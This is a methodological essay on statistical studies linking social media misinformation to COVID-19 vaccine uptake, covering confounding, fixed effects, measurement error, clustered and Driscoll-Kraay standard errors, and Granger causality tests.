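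The study also does not show that factual news discouraged people more than fake news did. The two coefficients in the table differ by 0.62. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.59² + 0.27²), or about 0.65, so the difference is smaller than one standard error. The coefficient for factual news is significant and the one for fake news is not, mainly because the factual-news estimate is more precise, with 159,283 users who shared factual news and only 10,925 who shared fake news.

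### Why would factual news go with fewer vaccinations?

Lyu and colleagues suggest that more news about vaccines led to more discussion and more worry, particularly among people who follow the news passively. As evidence, they point out that the users who shared only factual news had larger followings. They also cite an experiment by Loomba and colleagues in which more people opposed vaccination after reading accurate information.

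The follower counts do little to support the explanation, because a large audience increases the influence of an encouraging story as much as that of a frightening one. The team would have to show that the news was discouraging on balance, and a list of 77 domains cannot be used to distinguish a report of a blood clot from a notice that a clinic has opened. Some of the news was discouraging, such as the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death.

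The experiment is also weaker support than it appears. According to HIFA's *BMJ and Disinformation (3)* (2024), a post on a health-information forum, 3,000 people in each country saw misinformation and a comparison group of 1,000 saw accurate information. Without a third group that read nothing about vaccines, a rise in opposition among the 1,000 could come from the accurate information or from answering the same question twice.

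Other explanations do not involve any effect of news. One is that some states were running out of unvaccinated people. Suppose that 60% of residents in one state and 45% in another already have a first dose, and that 1% of the unvaccinated in each come forward every day. The first state then vaccinates 0.40 people per hundred residents a day and the second 0.55. If the share of users posting factual news is ten percentage points higher in the first state, the regression coefficient is −1.5, larger in magnitude than the published one, even though the unvaccinated are equally willing in both states. Lyu and colleagues found more fact-sharing users in New York, Connecticut and Massachusetts, where one would expect this to happen. They did not control for the share already vaccinated, although they had that figure and used it to calculate new vaccinations.

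This cannot fully explain the pattern, since states with more Biden voters and more graduates were still vaccinating faster. The team also noticed that Montana, Idaho and Wyoming had low vaccination coverage and high shares of both factual and fake news, and suggested that people there disagreed more. Such states have few Twitter users, so local newspapers and broadcasters may make up more of the total. Low uptake may also have led to news stories. High shares of factual news therefore occurred at both ends of the range of vaccination coverage, and states at each end had an ordinary reason for few new vaccinations.

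State fixed effects would distinguish between some of these explanations. If factual news discourages vaccination, a state's uptake should fall relative to other states' when its share of factual news rises. If the coefficient instead reflects lasting differences between states such as Montana and Massachusetts, adding fixed effects should shrink it towards zero. Saturation changes from week to week, so it would still need its own control. Until someone runs that regression, the coefficient is better evidence of which states were vaccinating slowly than of how news affected readers.

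### The same question across countries

A better-known result comes from countries instead of states. Wilson and Wiysonge (2020), in *Social media and vaccine hesitancy*, compared annual vaccination coverage in 166 countries with a five-point rating of foreign disinformation. A one-point higher rating was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in average coverage "year over year". They also reported that foreign disinformation increased negative tweets about vaccines by 15% in the median country.

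According to *Social Media and Vaccine Hesitancy*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, the coverage figures run from 2008 to 2018 and include the ten most commonly reported vaccine doses. The control variables, according to the same summary, were proxies for people's access to vaccines, ability to afford them and awareness of them. The tweets cover only 2018 and 2019, so the tweet analysis must rely mainly on differences between countries.

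The meaning of the coverage result depends heavily on whether each country had its own intercept, and the abstract mentions only a "large-n cross-country regression framework". A fall "year over year" could mean that coverage is two points lower in countries with a higher rating, that it drops by two points when a country's rating goes up, or that it declines two points faster every year where the rating is high. The first is a comparison between countries and the second a comparison within them.

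A second published figure narrows this down a little. Brandeis University's *Social media is feeding the anti-vaccination movement*, a news release from Wilson's university, gives the fall as 12% per decade, and the Communication Initiative's summary gives it as 12 percentage points. A fall of two points a year would add up to 20 over ten years. Two points a year and 12 per decade would both fit an equation that includes the previous year's coverage, with about 88% of any shortfall carrying over to the next year: 2 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … + 0.88⁹) is about 12. This equation is inferred from two rounded figures and could be written with or without country intercepts, so the result is safest to read as an association that may come partly from lasting differences between countries.

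The estimated effect is also very large. If it is the same at every step of the scale, a country that moved from the lowest rating to the highest would lose 48 points of coverage in a decade. A collapse like that would usually come from a civil war or a bankrupt health ministry, and a war can bring foreign propaganda too. Country fixed effects would not control for such an event, because they remove only differences between countries that stay constant over time. Wilson told Brandeis that when findings are this significant, "we start to wonder if there were variables we forgot to control for". *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy* (Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 36 studies, repeats the two-point figure and judges that the study controlled adequately for the main confounders. That judgement seems generous, because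 foreign propaganda alone seems unlikely to cause so large a fall.

### Experts as a measure of exposure

The rating comes from the Digital Society Project, which asks country experts about politics online. In an article for The Conversation, Wilson and Wiysonge explain that it measures how often foreign governments spread false information of any kind in a country, on a scale from "Never or almost never" to "Extremely often". A campaign about an election or a border therefore counts in full, even if it never mentions vaccines.

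Experts also differ in what they call "often". *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, which uses the project's matching question about governments that mislead their own citizens, describes a statistical model (Bayesian item response theory) that adjusts for this. The model treats each expert's answer as a sign of an underlying level that nobody observes, and estimates how strict each expert is. If one expert says "often" where colleagues say "sometimes" for the same countries, the model attributes the difference to the expert.

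The model cannot correct an error that the experts share. The project's data go back to 2000, before most social networks existed, so experts must have rated the early years in hindsight. By then they may have read about Russian accounts posting against vaccines, and they could have given a country a higher rating because of a well-known fall in vaccination there. The outcome would then have affected the measure of exposure, and no choice of intercepts would reveal this.

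Wilson co-wrote the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), so he knew the measure well, but a check by someone outside the project would be more convincing. Despite these problems, expert ratings have an advantage over tweets because they cover many countries where hardly anyone uses Twitter and no platform releases data. They are better suited to rough comparisons between countries than to measuring the small yearly changes that a fixed-effects regression depends on.

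### What fixed effects cost

When researchers leave out state fixed effects, it is usually because these remove most of the variation in exposure along with much of the confounding. Lin and Mirsattari (2026), in *Political polarization, educational attainment, and childhood vaccination coverage in the United States*, studied measles vaccination and the Republican vote share from 2014 to 2024. Differences between states accounted for 99.1% of the variance in vote share, with a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points between states and 1.1 within them. State fixed effects would have left almost no variation in vote share to study, so their main regression used only year effects. In that regression, coverage was 1.09 points lower for every additional ten points of Republican vote share.

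Their choice was reasonable for describing where coverage is low. But it does not account for other lasting differences between Republican and Democratic states, and their own county data show that such differences can change a coefficient's sign, as happened in the invented panel. Across counties in California, Maryland, Michigan and Texas, the coefficient on vote share changed sign once they controlled for the white share of the population. With an intercept for each state, it became negative again, at −4.32, but the interval ran from −10.84 to 2.19.

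A less visible cost comes from errors in measuring exposure. Suppose the measured exposure equals the true exposure plus random noise that is unrelated to everything else. On average, the regression then gives

estimated b = true b × (true variance / total variance)

The ratio in brackets is the reliability of the measure. Noise makes it less than 1, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. This happens because noise makes some states look highly exposed when they were not. Their uptake is no lower than usual, so including them flattens the fitted line.

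In a hypothetical example, measured exposure has a total variance of 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from stable differences between states, 0.1 from true changes within states and 0.1 from noise. Without fixed effects, the reliability is (0.8 + 0.1)/1.0, or 0.9, so if there is no confounding, the estimate of a true coefficient of −1.0 is about −0.9. State fixed effects remove the 0.8 but leave the noise, so the reliability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.5, and the estimate of the same coefficient is −0.5.

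Time effects can lower reliability further. If half of the true change is a national movement that all states share, removing it leaves 0.05 of true change against 0.1 of noise, and reliability drops to a third. The noise stays because random errors are independent across states. State controls also lower reliability. If they explain 0.6 of the 0.8 of stable variance, 0.3 of true variance remains against 0.1 of noise, for a reliability of 0.75.

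State fixed effects also reduce precision. They leave only 0.2 of the original variance in measured exposure, so the standard error grows by a factor of √5, about 2.2, if the errors in predicting uptake stay the same size. Together with the smaller coefficient, this would move a result from four standard errors away from zero to only one. In practice the loss of precision is usually smaller, because the state intercepts also explain part of the variation in uptake.

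The Twitter data probably contain considerable noise, even in weekly totals. If people posted independently, chance alone would move the average state's weekly count of about 52 fake-news tweets by about 14%, and the count in the state with the fewest tweets by roughly 75%. Retweets come in bursts, which would add to the noise. A fixed-effects regression on these data could easily give a coefficient near zero even if fake news did reduce uptake.

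Some errors, though, are stable, and these make fixed effects more attractive. If Twitter users in one state are always less typical of its residents than users elsewhere, the state's measured exposure is wrong by about the same amount every week, and the state intercept removes this error along with the true differences between states. If 0.3 of the 0.8 of stable variance were error of this kind, the reliability would be 0.6 without fixed effects and 0.5 with them, a small loss in return for removing every lasting confounder.

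Researchers can estimate part of the noise in the exposure measure from their own data. They split each state's users at random into two halves, compute exposure separately for each half, remove the state and time averages, and calculate the correlation *r* between the results. The reliability of the full sample is then 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.33 means a reliability of about 0.5. Dividing the fixed-effects coefficient by the reliability corrects for the shrinkage this noise causes, and widens the interval by the same factor. The method captures the noise from having few users but not errors common to both halves, such as the gap between what people share and what they see.

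As a check, Lin and Mirsattari also estimated both comparisons at once, using a Mundlak decomposition. This splits exposure into a state's average over the whole period and its departure from that average in a given week, and estimates a separate coefficient for each. In the invented panel, with the share of graduates and time effects included, the coefficient is −2 on the averages and −1 on the departures. Comparing the two coefficients shows how much of a headline number comes from differences between states.

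Random error alone could produce the whole gap between the two coefficients, without any confounding. Averaging over many weeks cancels most of the error in a state's mean, so with the variances above, a true effect of −1.0 would appear as nearly −1.0 between states and −0.5 within them. A slow effect could also contribute to the gap. If false claims reduce trust over several years, the damage is part of a state's lasting level of uptake, and a ten-week regression with state fixed effects removes it along with the confounders.

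## Computing the standard errors: what clustering by time assumes

The textbook standard error treats each of the 3,650 rows in a panel of 50 states over 73 days as separate evidence. This makes the coefficient look more precise than it is, because a single cause can produce errors in many rows. On Memorial Day, 31 May 2021, many clinics across the country probably closed, so uptake would have fallen short of its predicted level in most states at once. A state that vaccinates fewer people on Monday than its income, politics and news sharing would predict will very likely do so again on Tuesday.

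How much harm this does depends on exposure as well as on the errors. The least-squares estimate can be written as

estimated b = true b + Σ(x × e) / Σx²

Here *x* is a row's exposure minus the value predicted by the other variables in the equation, *e* is the row's error, and Σ is the sum over all rows. If a state has unexpectedly high exposure and unexpectedly low uptake every day, its products x × e are all negative and accumulate instead of cancelling out. If its exposure changed at random from day to day, the products would mostly cancel even though its uptake stayed low.

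### Which pairs of rows may be correlated

The 3,650 rows form about 6.7 million pairs. Of these, 131,400 share a state but not a day, 89,425 share a day but not a state, and the other 6.4 million differ in both. The usual methods for computing standard errors differ in which of these pairs they allow to have correlated errors.

| Method | Same state, different days | Different states, same day | Different states, different days |
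|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no |
| Time-clustered | no | yes | no |
| State-clustered | yes | no | no |
| Two-way clustered | yes | yes | no |
| Driscoll-Kraay | up to a chosen gap in days | yes | up to a chosen gap in days |

A cluster is a group of rows whose errors may be correlated in any way at all, as long as they are unrelated to the errors in other groups. The most widely used formula, according to MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, adds up the products within each cluster, squares each sum, and adds the squares:

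variance of b = c × Σ(cluster sum of x × e)² / (Σx²)²

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The factor *c* is a small-sample correction, G/(G − 1) × (N − 1)/(N − k), for *G* clusters, *N* rows and *k* coefficients. Squaring a cluster's sum brings in the product of every pair of rows in that cluster, so the formula accounts for their correlation.

The first invented panel has three states, three weeks and b = −2.6. Here *x* is exposure minus its average of 4, and Σx² is 30. The products add up to −6.6 for state A, 4.2 for B and 2.4 for C. Their squares total 67.0, and dividing by 30² gives 0.074. The correction is 3/2 × 8/7, or 1.71, so the variance is 0.128 and the state-clustered standard error is 0.36.

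The clustered standard error is smaller than the ordinary one of 0.48 because three clusters are far too few. Least squares sets *b* so that the products add up to exactly zero over the whole panel, and with only three states this tends to make the measured sums smaller than the true ones.

Two-way clustering adds the state-clustered variance to the time-clustered variance, then subtracts the variance computed with every row as its own cluster, which would otherwise be counted twice. In supplementary simulations with 100 firms, 100 years, and lasting firm and year effects, Petersen found that clustering on only one dimension made standard errors about 30% too small, while two-way clustering made them nearly correct.

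The Driscoll-Kraay method adds up the products over all states for each day, then allows each day's sum to be correlated with the sums for nearby days. Because each sum includes every state, the method also accounts for a scare that starts in Florida on Monday and lowers uptake in Georgia on Tuesday.

### Where Fama-MacBeth works and where it fails

Lyu and colleagues used a Fama-MacBeth regression, whose basic standard error comes from the spread of the daily coefficients:

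standard error = standard deviation of the daily coefficients / √T

where *T* is the number of days. Like clustering by time, this assumes that each day's coefficient is a fresh piece of evidence.

National shocks do not violate that assumption. If a shock lowers uptake equally everywhere, the day's intercept absorbs it. If it lowers uptake more in high-exposure states, it shifts that day's coefficient and adds to the spread across days. But a lasting gap between states pulls every day's coefficient in the same direction. The daily coefficients then agree closely, so the standard error is small even though they may all be wrong by the same amount. In the invented four-state panel, the weekly coefficients were −2.25 and −1.83, which gives a Fama-MacBeth standard error of 0.21, but the second week mostly repeats the first week's comparison of the same four states.

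Petersen (2009), in *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets*, measured how large the problem can be by simulating data. Each dataset had 500 firms observed for 10 years and a true coefficient of 1. The explanatory variable and the error each had one part that was specific to the firm and another that was drawn anew every year. Petersen ran 5,000 simulations for each setting and compared the standard errors from each method with the true standard error, given by the standard deviation of the 5,000 estimates.

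The table shows two of the settings. In one, a permanent firm effect makes up half the variance of both the variable and the error. In the other, the firm effect fades, with a correlation of 0.9 between one year and the next. A false alarm is a dataset in which a test at the 1% level rejects the true coefficient, so the false-alarm rate should be 1%.

| Method | Standard error, permanent effect | False alarms | Standard error, fading effect | False alarms |
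|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.051 | 1% | 0.066 | 1% |
| Ordinary | 0.028 | 16% | 0.028 | 27% |
| Fama-MacBeth | 0.024 | 25% | 0.019 | 47% |
| Fama-MacBeth, corrected for serial correlation | 0.022 | 32% | 0.039 | 29% |
| Clustered by firm | 0.051 | 1% | 0.067 | 1% |

Fama-MacBeth does worse than making no adjustment. Its estimated standard error falls as the permanent effect grows, even though the true standard error rises. With three quarters of the variance permanent, half of the tests were false positives.

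The correction in the fourth row of results estimates the correlation θ between one year's coefficient and the next, and multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)/(1 − θ). This makes the standard error less accurate when the firm effect is permanent. A permanent effect shifts all ten coefficients and their average by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they vary around that average. The estimated θ was slightly negative (−0.12 on average, because there were only ten years), which shrank the standard error further. The correction does better with fading effects and long panels. With 50 periods, its false-alarm rate fell to 7% when the whole effect faded, but stayed at 28% when part of it was permanent.

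When Petersen replaced the firm effect with shocks common to all firms in a year, the ranking reversed. With half the variance coming from these shocks, the true standard error of the ordinary regression was nearly 11 times the reported one, while the Fama-MacBeth standard error was almost exactly right. Financial economists developed Fama-MacBeth for stock returns, and in the returns data Petersen examined, a company's errors were almost uncorrelated from month to month. Company debt is more persistent, and when Petersen regressed it on company characteristics, the coefficient on profit margin was 3.1 standard errors from zero using Fama-MacBeth but only 0.9 using standard errors clustered by firm. In its persistence, a state's vaccination rate seems much more like company debt than stock returns.

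### How 73 days can amount to two

For permanent effects, Petersen derives how far the ordinary variance falls short. The true variance is larger by the factor

1 + (T − 1) × ρx × ρe

where *T* is the number of periods, ρx is the correlation between a unit's exposure in any two periods, and ρe is the same correlation for its errors. If either is zero, the factor is 1 and the ordinary standard error is correct. The true variance of the Fama-MacBeth coefficient grows by the same factor.

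With 73 days and illustrative correlations of 0.9 for exposure and 0.5 for the errors, the factor is 1 + 72 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 33.4, so the true standard error is √33.4, or about 5.8, times the naive one. Each state's 73 days contain about as much information as 2.2 independent days. The coefficient Lyu and colleagues report for factual news seems to be 3.5 standard errors from zero. If its standard error were naive and the correlations were this high, it would be only 0.6 true standard errors from zero.

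A researcher should estimate both correlations from the data, after removing what the controls explain. Even if the errors were much less correlated, with ρe = 0.1, the true standard error would be 2.7 times the naive one. The correlation in exposure could also be lower than 0.9, particularly for the noisy fake-news series, and the naive standard error would then be closer to the true one.

Collecting data for longer hardly reduces the true standard error when the differences between states are permanent. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, going from 73 to 146 days would reduce it by less than 1%, while the naive standard error would fall by 29%. Adding more states would be more useful, but the country has only 50.

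### Seven-day averages and the Newey-West correction

The overlapping seven-day averages that Lyu and colleagues used create correlation even where there was none. If the original days were independent, the averages have a correlation of 6/7 one day apart, 5/7 two days apart, and zero from seven days on. For correlations that change with distance, Petersen gives a more general factor:

1 + (2/T) × Σ(T − k) × ρx(k) × ρe(k)

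Here *k* is the number of days between two observations, and the sum runs from 1 to T − 1. Smoothing both exposure and uptake gives a factor of 4.6 for 73 days, so the true standard error is 2.1 times the naive one, before accounting for any lasting differences between states.

The Newey-West correction accounts for correlation between nearby periods. The researcher chooses a maximum lag *M*, and the formula weights the products of observations *j* periods apart by 1 − j/(M + 1). With a maximum lag of six days, products of observations one day apart get a weight of 6/7, those six days apart get 1/7, and those further apart get zero.

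A six-day Newey-West correction, applied within each state, raises the standard error to about 1.9 times the naive one in the smoothing example, close to the correct 2.1. It also gives about 1.9 when there are permanent gaps between states and the correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, but the correct figure is then 5.8. Even the longest possible lag, 72 days, gives only 4.7, because the correction gives less weight to pairs of days that are further apart. The six-day correction therefore removes most of the understatement caused by smoothing and by shocks that last a few days, but leaves most of the understatement caused by lasting differences between states.

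Researchers can also apply the correction to the series of daily Fama-MacBeth coefficients. It then misses permanent gaps, however many lags it includes, because it uses each coefficient's deviation from the average coefficient, and the gaps shift both.

State fixed effects remove a permanent gap between states from the errors, but not a gap that slowly opens or closes. In Petersen's simulation with a fading effect, the ordinary standard error was still 42% too small even with a separate intercept for each firm, and clustering by firm corrected it. Ordinary standard errors could also be too small here if a state's campaign lost momentum over several weeks.

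### Driscoll-Kraay errors in a study of vaccine mandates

A study of tweets about vaccine mandates made very different choices with data of the same shape. Hsieh (2025), in *Psychological reactance to vaccine mandates on Twitter*, asked whether vaccine tweets in a state became angrier when more of them were about mandates. The panel covers the 50 states and Washington, D.C., over 243 days from July 2021, or 12,393 rows. The regression has both state and date fixed effects, with Driscoll-Kraay standard errors to allow for correlation across states and over time. Anger rose with the share of mandate tweets, as did the use of words such as "freedom". (The outcome is the tone of tweets, so the study does not show whether mandates changed uptake.)

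Driscoll-Kraay standard errors allow for shocks that the fixed effects do not absorb. For example, when the Supreme Court ruled on the federal mandates on 13 January 2022, the reaction was probably stronger in some states than in others and may have lasted for days.

These standard errors depend on having many periods and on the correlation over time fading within the chosen lag. A panel of 243 daily observations suits them better than one of 73 overlapping averages. But if anger in a state drifted over months, they could still be too small, and clustering by state would be a useful check. Standard errors that are too small could matter for the tweets about public health officials, where only two of Hsieh's four measures of negativity and anger rose significantly.

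### Should the states be clusters at all?

So far the case for clustering by state has rested on correlation in the data. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the decision should depend instead on how units were sampled and how they came to be exposed. On this view, clustering is appropriate if the researcher sampled some clusters from a larger population of clusters, or if exposure was assigned to whole clusters or varied systematically between them.

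They illustrate the argument with an invented population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the others, so its average effect is zero. Each person gets the treatment by coin flip, and the researcher samples 1% of the people at random. The unclustered standard error is 0.007, and its 95% intervals contain the true average 95% of the time. The clustered standard error is 0.051, seven times as large, and its intervals always contain the true average, so they are much too wide. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. The sample would look the same in both cases, so no test on the data can show which standard error is correct.

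In the state panels, the reason to cluster comes from exposure. All rows for a state on a given day share one exposure figure, and states with high exposure one day tend to have high exposure the next. This is closer to assigning exposure to whole states than to assigning it independently to each state every day. Sampling gives no further reason to cluster if the question is about these 50 states, because all of them are in the data. Abadie and colleagues' formal results cover only data from a single point in time, and they leave panels to later work, so applying their argument here is an extrapolation.

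Their results also suggest that state-clustered errors may be somewhat too large if the effect of false claims varies by state. They have no general way to improve on the usual formula when everyone in a cluster has the same exposure.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, accept that clustered standard errors can be too large for a finite population, but keep the traditional view that the data are one random outcome of an underlying process. That view fits most uses of the vaccine studies better, because people usually want to generalise from 50 states over 73 days in 2021 to what false claims will do in another year, or to what AI-produced content might do.

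### Few clusters, or a few that dominate

Clustering by state gives 50 clusters, which researchers often consider enough for reliable standard errors. In their 2022 guide, MacKinnon and colleagues reject any such threshold, because clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones. They give the example of research on American company law, where about half of all incorporations are in Delaware. In simulations with half the sample in one cluster, tests at the 5% level gave false positives almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters.

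In a panel with one row per state per day, the state clusters are equal in size, but some can still influence the estimate more than others. Weighting by population gives California about an eighth of the total weight. Without weights, a small state with extreme exposure figures can dominate the estimate.

MacKinnon and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the coefficient with each cluster left out in turn. These estimates also provide a better standard error, the jackknife. Its variance is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared differences between these estimates and the original one. In the three-state panel, the coefficient is −1.7 without state A, −2.75 without B and −2.6 without C, so the estimate clearly depends a good deal on state A. The jackknife standard error is 0.74, about twice the 0.36 from the usual formula.

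They also recommend comparing the coefficient with a *t* distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With 50 states this changes little, since the 95% interval extends 2.01 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With the three-state panel it extends 4.3 standard errors, so the interval runs from about −5.8 to 0.6.

Their other main recommendation, the wild cluster bootstrap, works by simulation. The researcher fits the regression with the coefficient on exposure fixed at zero and keeps the errors. For each state, a coin flip decides whether to reverse the sign of all its errors, which preserves the correlation within the state. Adding these errors back to the regression's predictions creates a new dataset in which exposure has no effect. The researcher repeats this about 10,000 times, estimating the coefficient each time, and counts how often the coefficient divided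 by its standard error is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

These methods don't work well when only a few clusters receive a treatment, such as a policy that two states adopted. With a single treated cluster, the usual clustered standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more, while bootstrap tests are usually so conservative that they almost never detect an effect.

Repeated rows can also make the panel look larger than it is. *Cross-national patterns of COVID-19 vaccination coverage by vaccine type* (Al-Zyoud, Erekat and Abudayah, 2026) started with 1,034 rows, one for each vaccine product in each of 195 countries, but a country's coverage was the same in all its rows. Clustering by country gave unreliable results, so the study reduced the data to one row per country. In the repeated rows, differences between products had been highly significant (p of about one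 in a million). In the country data, with controls for income and region, the share of mRNA vaccines had no significant relation to coverage. The added controls explain part of this change. When exposure hardly changes over time, averaging a state panel to 50 rows is a similarly simple check, although it loses the comparison within states.

### Choosing a standard error

For a daily state panel, the following procedure covers the main risks:

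1. Decide on the coefficients first, including whether to use state and time effects, then list the shocks that could remain in the errors. With county data, cluster by state if state policies or media affect many counties together.
2. Compute ordinary, time-clustered, state-clustered and two-way standard errors. If the state-clustered one is much larger than the ordinary one, errors persist within states, and neither time clustering nor plain Fama-MacBeth is adequate.
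3. Use state clustering as the default when the equation has time effects. Switch to two-way clustering if the time-clustered error is also well above the ordinary one, and add Driscoll-Kraay errors as a check if shocks spread between states over several days.
4. Leave out each state in turn, and report the jackknife standard error and the wild cluster bootstrap alongside the usual one.
5. Replace exposure with an artificial series that is random but equally persistent, and repeat this many times. A test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of the runs. If it finds one in 30%, the standard error is too small.

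When the methods disagree, a cautious rule of thumb described by MacKinnon and colleagues is to cluster at the level that gives the largest standard error. This can hide a real effect, but choosing the level with a statistical test leads to too many false positives, because the test sometimes misses correlation.

All of these methods estimate how much a coefficient would vary by chance, but none corrects the coefficient. In Hsieh's data, 49% of mandate tweets were angry, compared with 34% of other vaccine tweets, and both kinds count towards a state's average anger. If the mandate share rises by ten percentage points, the share of angry tweets rises by about 1.5 points even if neither kind becomes angrier. Driscoll-Kraay errors cannot distinguish this change in the mix of tweets from a change in people's mood. If political leaning confounds the −2.6 in the first invented panel, a better standard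 error measures the estimate's precision more accurately but does not remove the confounding.

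## Testing whether the association is causal

In the first half of 2021, states whose Twitter users shared more vaccine misinformation vaccinated fewer people. Republican politics, existing distrust of vaccines or alarming news could explain this even if the tweets changed nobody's mind. Researchers usually add controls, which change the association a good deal.

### The association as controls are added

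The correlation of −0.731 in *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* has no controls. It compares the share of each state's residents vaccinated by 6 June with the ratio of tweets linking to unreliable sites to tweets linking to reliable ones. This ratio accounts for about half of the variation in vaccination between states (r² = 0.53). Pierri and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.49 between daily doses in late March and the average share of users' vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility sites. States' vaccination rates had moved further apart by June, which may partly explain the difference. The ratio also falls when people share more mainstream news, even if they share just as much misinformation.

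Pierri and colleagues then ran a regression on a single cross-section of the 50 states, with daily doses per million residents as the outcome. Pierri, Perry and colleagues' *The impact of online misinformation on U.S. COVID-19 vaccinations*, an early version of the study, includes the full tables. The first row below is not in those tables but follows from the other published figures.

| Controls | Change in daily doses per million for each percentage point of misinformation | Standard error |
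|---|---|---|
| None | about −5,300 | about 1,360 |
| Republican vote share | −3,445 | 1,240 |
| Republican vote share and seven others | −3,518 | 1,277 |

The last coefficient is the published result (p = 0.009). A full percentage point of misinformation is a very large difference between states. The team predicts about 20% fewer doses across the whole range of misinformation, which implies that the highest and lowest states are only about half a point apart. That half-point is associated with as large a drop in doses as a 27-point increase in the Republican vote share.

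Controlling for vote share removes about a third of the raw association. Adding the other seven controls (poverty, age, four racial and ethnic groups, and COVID-19 deaths) hardly changes the coefficient, although it raises the share of variation explained from 46% to 64%. This is mildly reassuring, but a control can change the coefficient only if it is related to both misinformation and uptake, and these seven may have had little to do with misinformation.

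The uptake regression gives every state equal weight, so Wyoming counts as much as California. The hesitancy regressions weight each state by its number of survey responses. In these, each additional point of misinformation is associated with 6.9 more percentage points of hesitancy.

For counties, the team had data on hesitancy but not on uptake. In a regression across 548 counties that controls for vote share, among other variables, a doubling of misinformation is associated with about 0.7 points more hesitancy. When a second regression allows the slope to differ by majority party, a doubling is associated with 3.0 points more hesitancy in Democratic counties but only 0.6 in Republican ones. Pierri and colleagues suggest that Republican counties may already have reached the maximum of about 30% hesitant, so misinformation had little room to raise it.

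Political differences among Democratic counties probably explain some of their steep slope. The second regression drops vote share and records only which party had the majority, so it treats a county with 15% Republican voters as politically identical to one with 49%. In the same data, ten more points of Republican vote go with about 30% more misinformation and 3.7 points more hesitancy. The share of variation explained also falls from 80% to 66% when the majority party replaces vote share. The same problem affects Republican counties, so the two slopes may still differ, but a regression with both vote share and the interaction would be a fairer test.

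### The later study of 855 counties

*A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Dong, Nixon and Gardner, 2024) found no significant association between the same Twitter measure and the percentage of a county's residents who had received no dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine by 15 December 2021. The study uses a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each variable instead of a straight line. The controls include Republican vote, income, education, race, television news viewing, COVID-19 cases, and measles vaccination among kindergarten children in 2019. Republican vote had the strongest association with the unvaccinated share.

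Dong and colleagues suggest four reasons for the difference: later vaccination data, a different set of counties, a different type of model and more controls. The set of counties is probably the least important. Dong and colleagues included counties with at least 50 located Twitter accounts, while Pierri and colleagues required at least 100. But when Pierri and colleagues lowered their threshold to 50, the coefficient for hesitancy barely changed.

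The difference in outcomes matters more. Pierri and colleagues never tested uptake at county level, so the later study does not directly contradict them. Their state result also covers doses given in one week of March, whereas the later study measures who was still unvaccinated in December. If false claims made people wait three months, the claims would have reduced doses in March without changing the number of people unvaccinated in December.

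The extra controls could also explain the difference. Measles vaccination in 2019 reflects how parents felt about vaccines before COVID-19. If the association disappears once the model includes this variable, the tweets were probably a sign of an older distrust. Dong and colleagues report the Twitter result only with all the controls included. Adding them one at a time would show which ones mattered.

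### Partisanship beyond the vote

Vote share measures how many people in a state vote Republican, but not how strongly they hold their political views. Two states may each have given Donald Trump 55% of the vote, while far more people in one regard the vaccination campaign as government overreach. If such people also share more links to low-credibility sites, the misinformation coefficient includes the effect of their politics.

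Pierri and colleagues found that the most shared low-credibility source was Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccination organisation, and that the top sources did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic states. The measure therefore seems to capture opposition to vaccines more than party loyalty. This weakens the partisan explanation but makes it more likely that the measure picks up people who had already decided against the vaccine.

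### Did hesitant people post more?

Most of the tweets that Pierri and colleagues collected were posted before the week in which they measured vaccine uptake, but this doesn't establish the direction of causation. Someone who had opposed vaccines for years could have posted in January and refused a dose in March.

Pierri and colleagues therefore tested for **Granger causality**, which asks whether past values of one series help to forecast another beyond what the second series' own past can do. They compared two equations for hesitancy in region *r* on day *t*:

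hesitancy(r,t) = Σ aᵢ × hesitancy(r,t−i) + error(r,t)

hesitancy(r,t) = Σ [aᵢ × hesitancy(r,t−i) + bᵢ × misinformation(r,t−i)] + error′(r,t)

The sums run over the previous six days, and all regions share the same coefficients. Before fitting the equations, the team standardised both series and removed each region's trend. The improvement in the forecast is

E = Σ error² − Σ error′²

*E* is almost always above zero, because adding even an irrelevant variable to a least-squares regression slightly improves the fit. To see how large an improvement chance would produce, the team shuffled the misinformation data 10,000 times and recalculated *E* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a larger improvement than the real data. It was 0.0519 for states and below 0.001 for counties, with a delay of about two to six days between misinformation and hesitancy.

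Both equations forecast survey answers rather than vaccinations, and they test only whether misinformation forecasts hesitancy. Researchers should also test the reverse, because if hesitancy forecast misinformation just as well, the case for misinformation as the cause would be much weaker. John Bryden, who co-wrote the study, told Justin Hendrix (2022) on the Tech Policy Press podcast *The Sunday Show* that his team would look at actual vaccine uptake next. That work led to the epidemic model in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*.

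### Does shuffling make the test too easy?

Shuffling the days removes the rises and falls over several days that real misinformation series probably have. This does not matter if six days of past hesitancy capture all the persistence in hesitancy, because the errors are then unrelated from day to day. If some persistence remains, two slow-moving series will sometimes drift together by chance, and shuffled series do not reproduce this.

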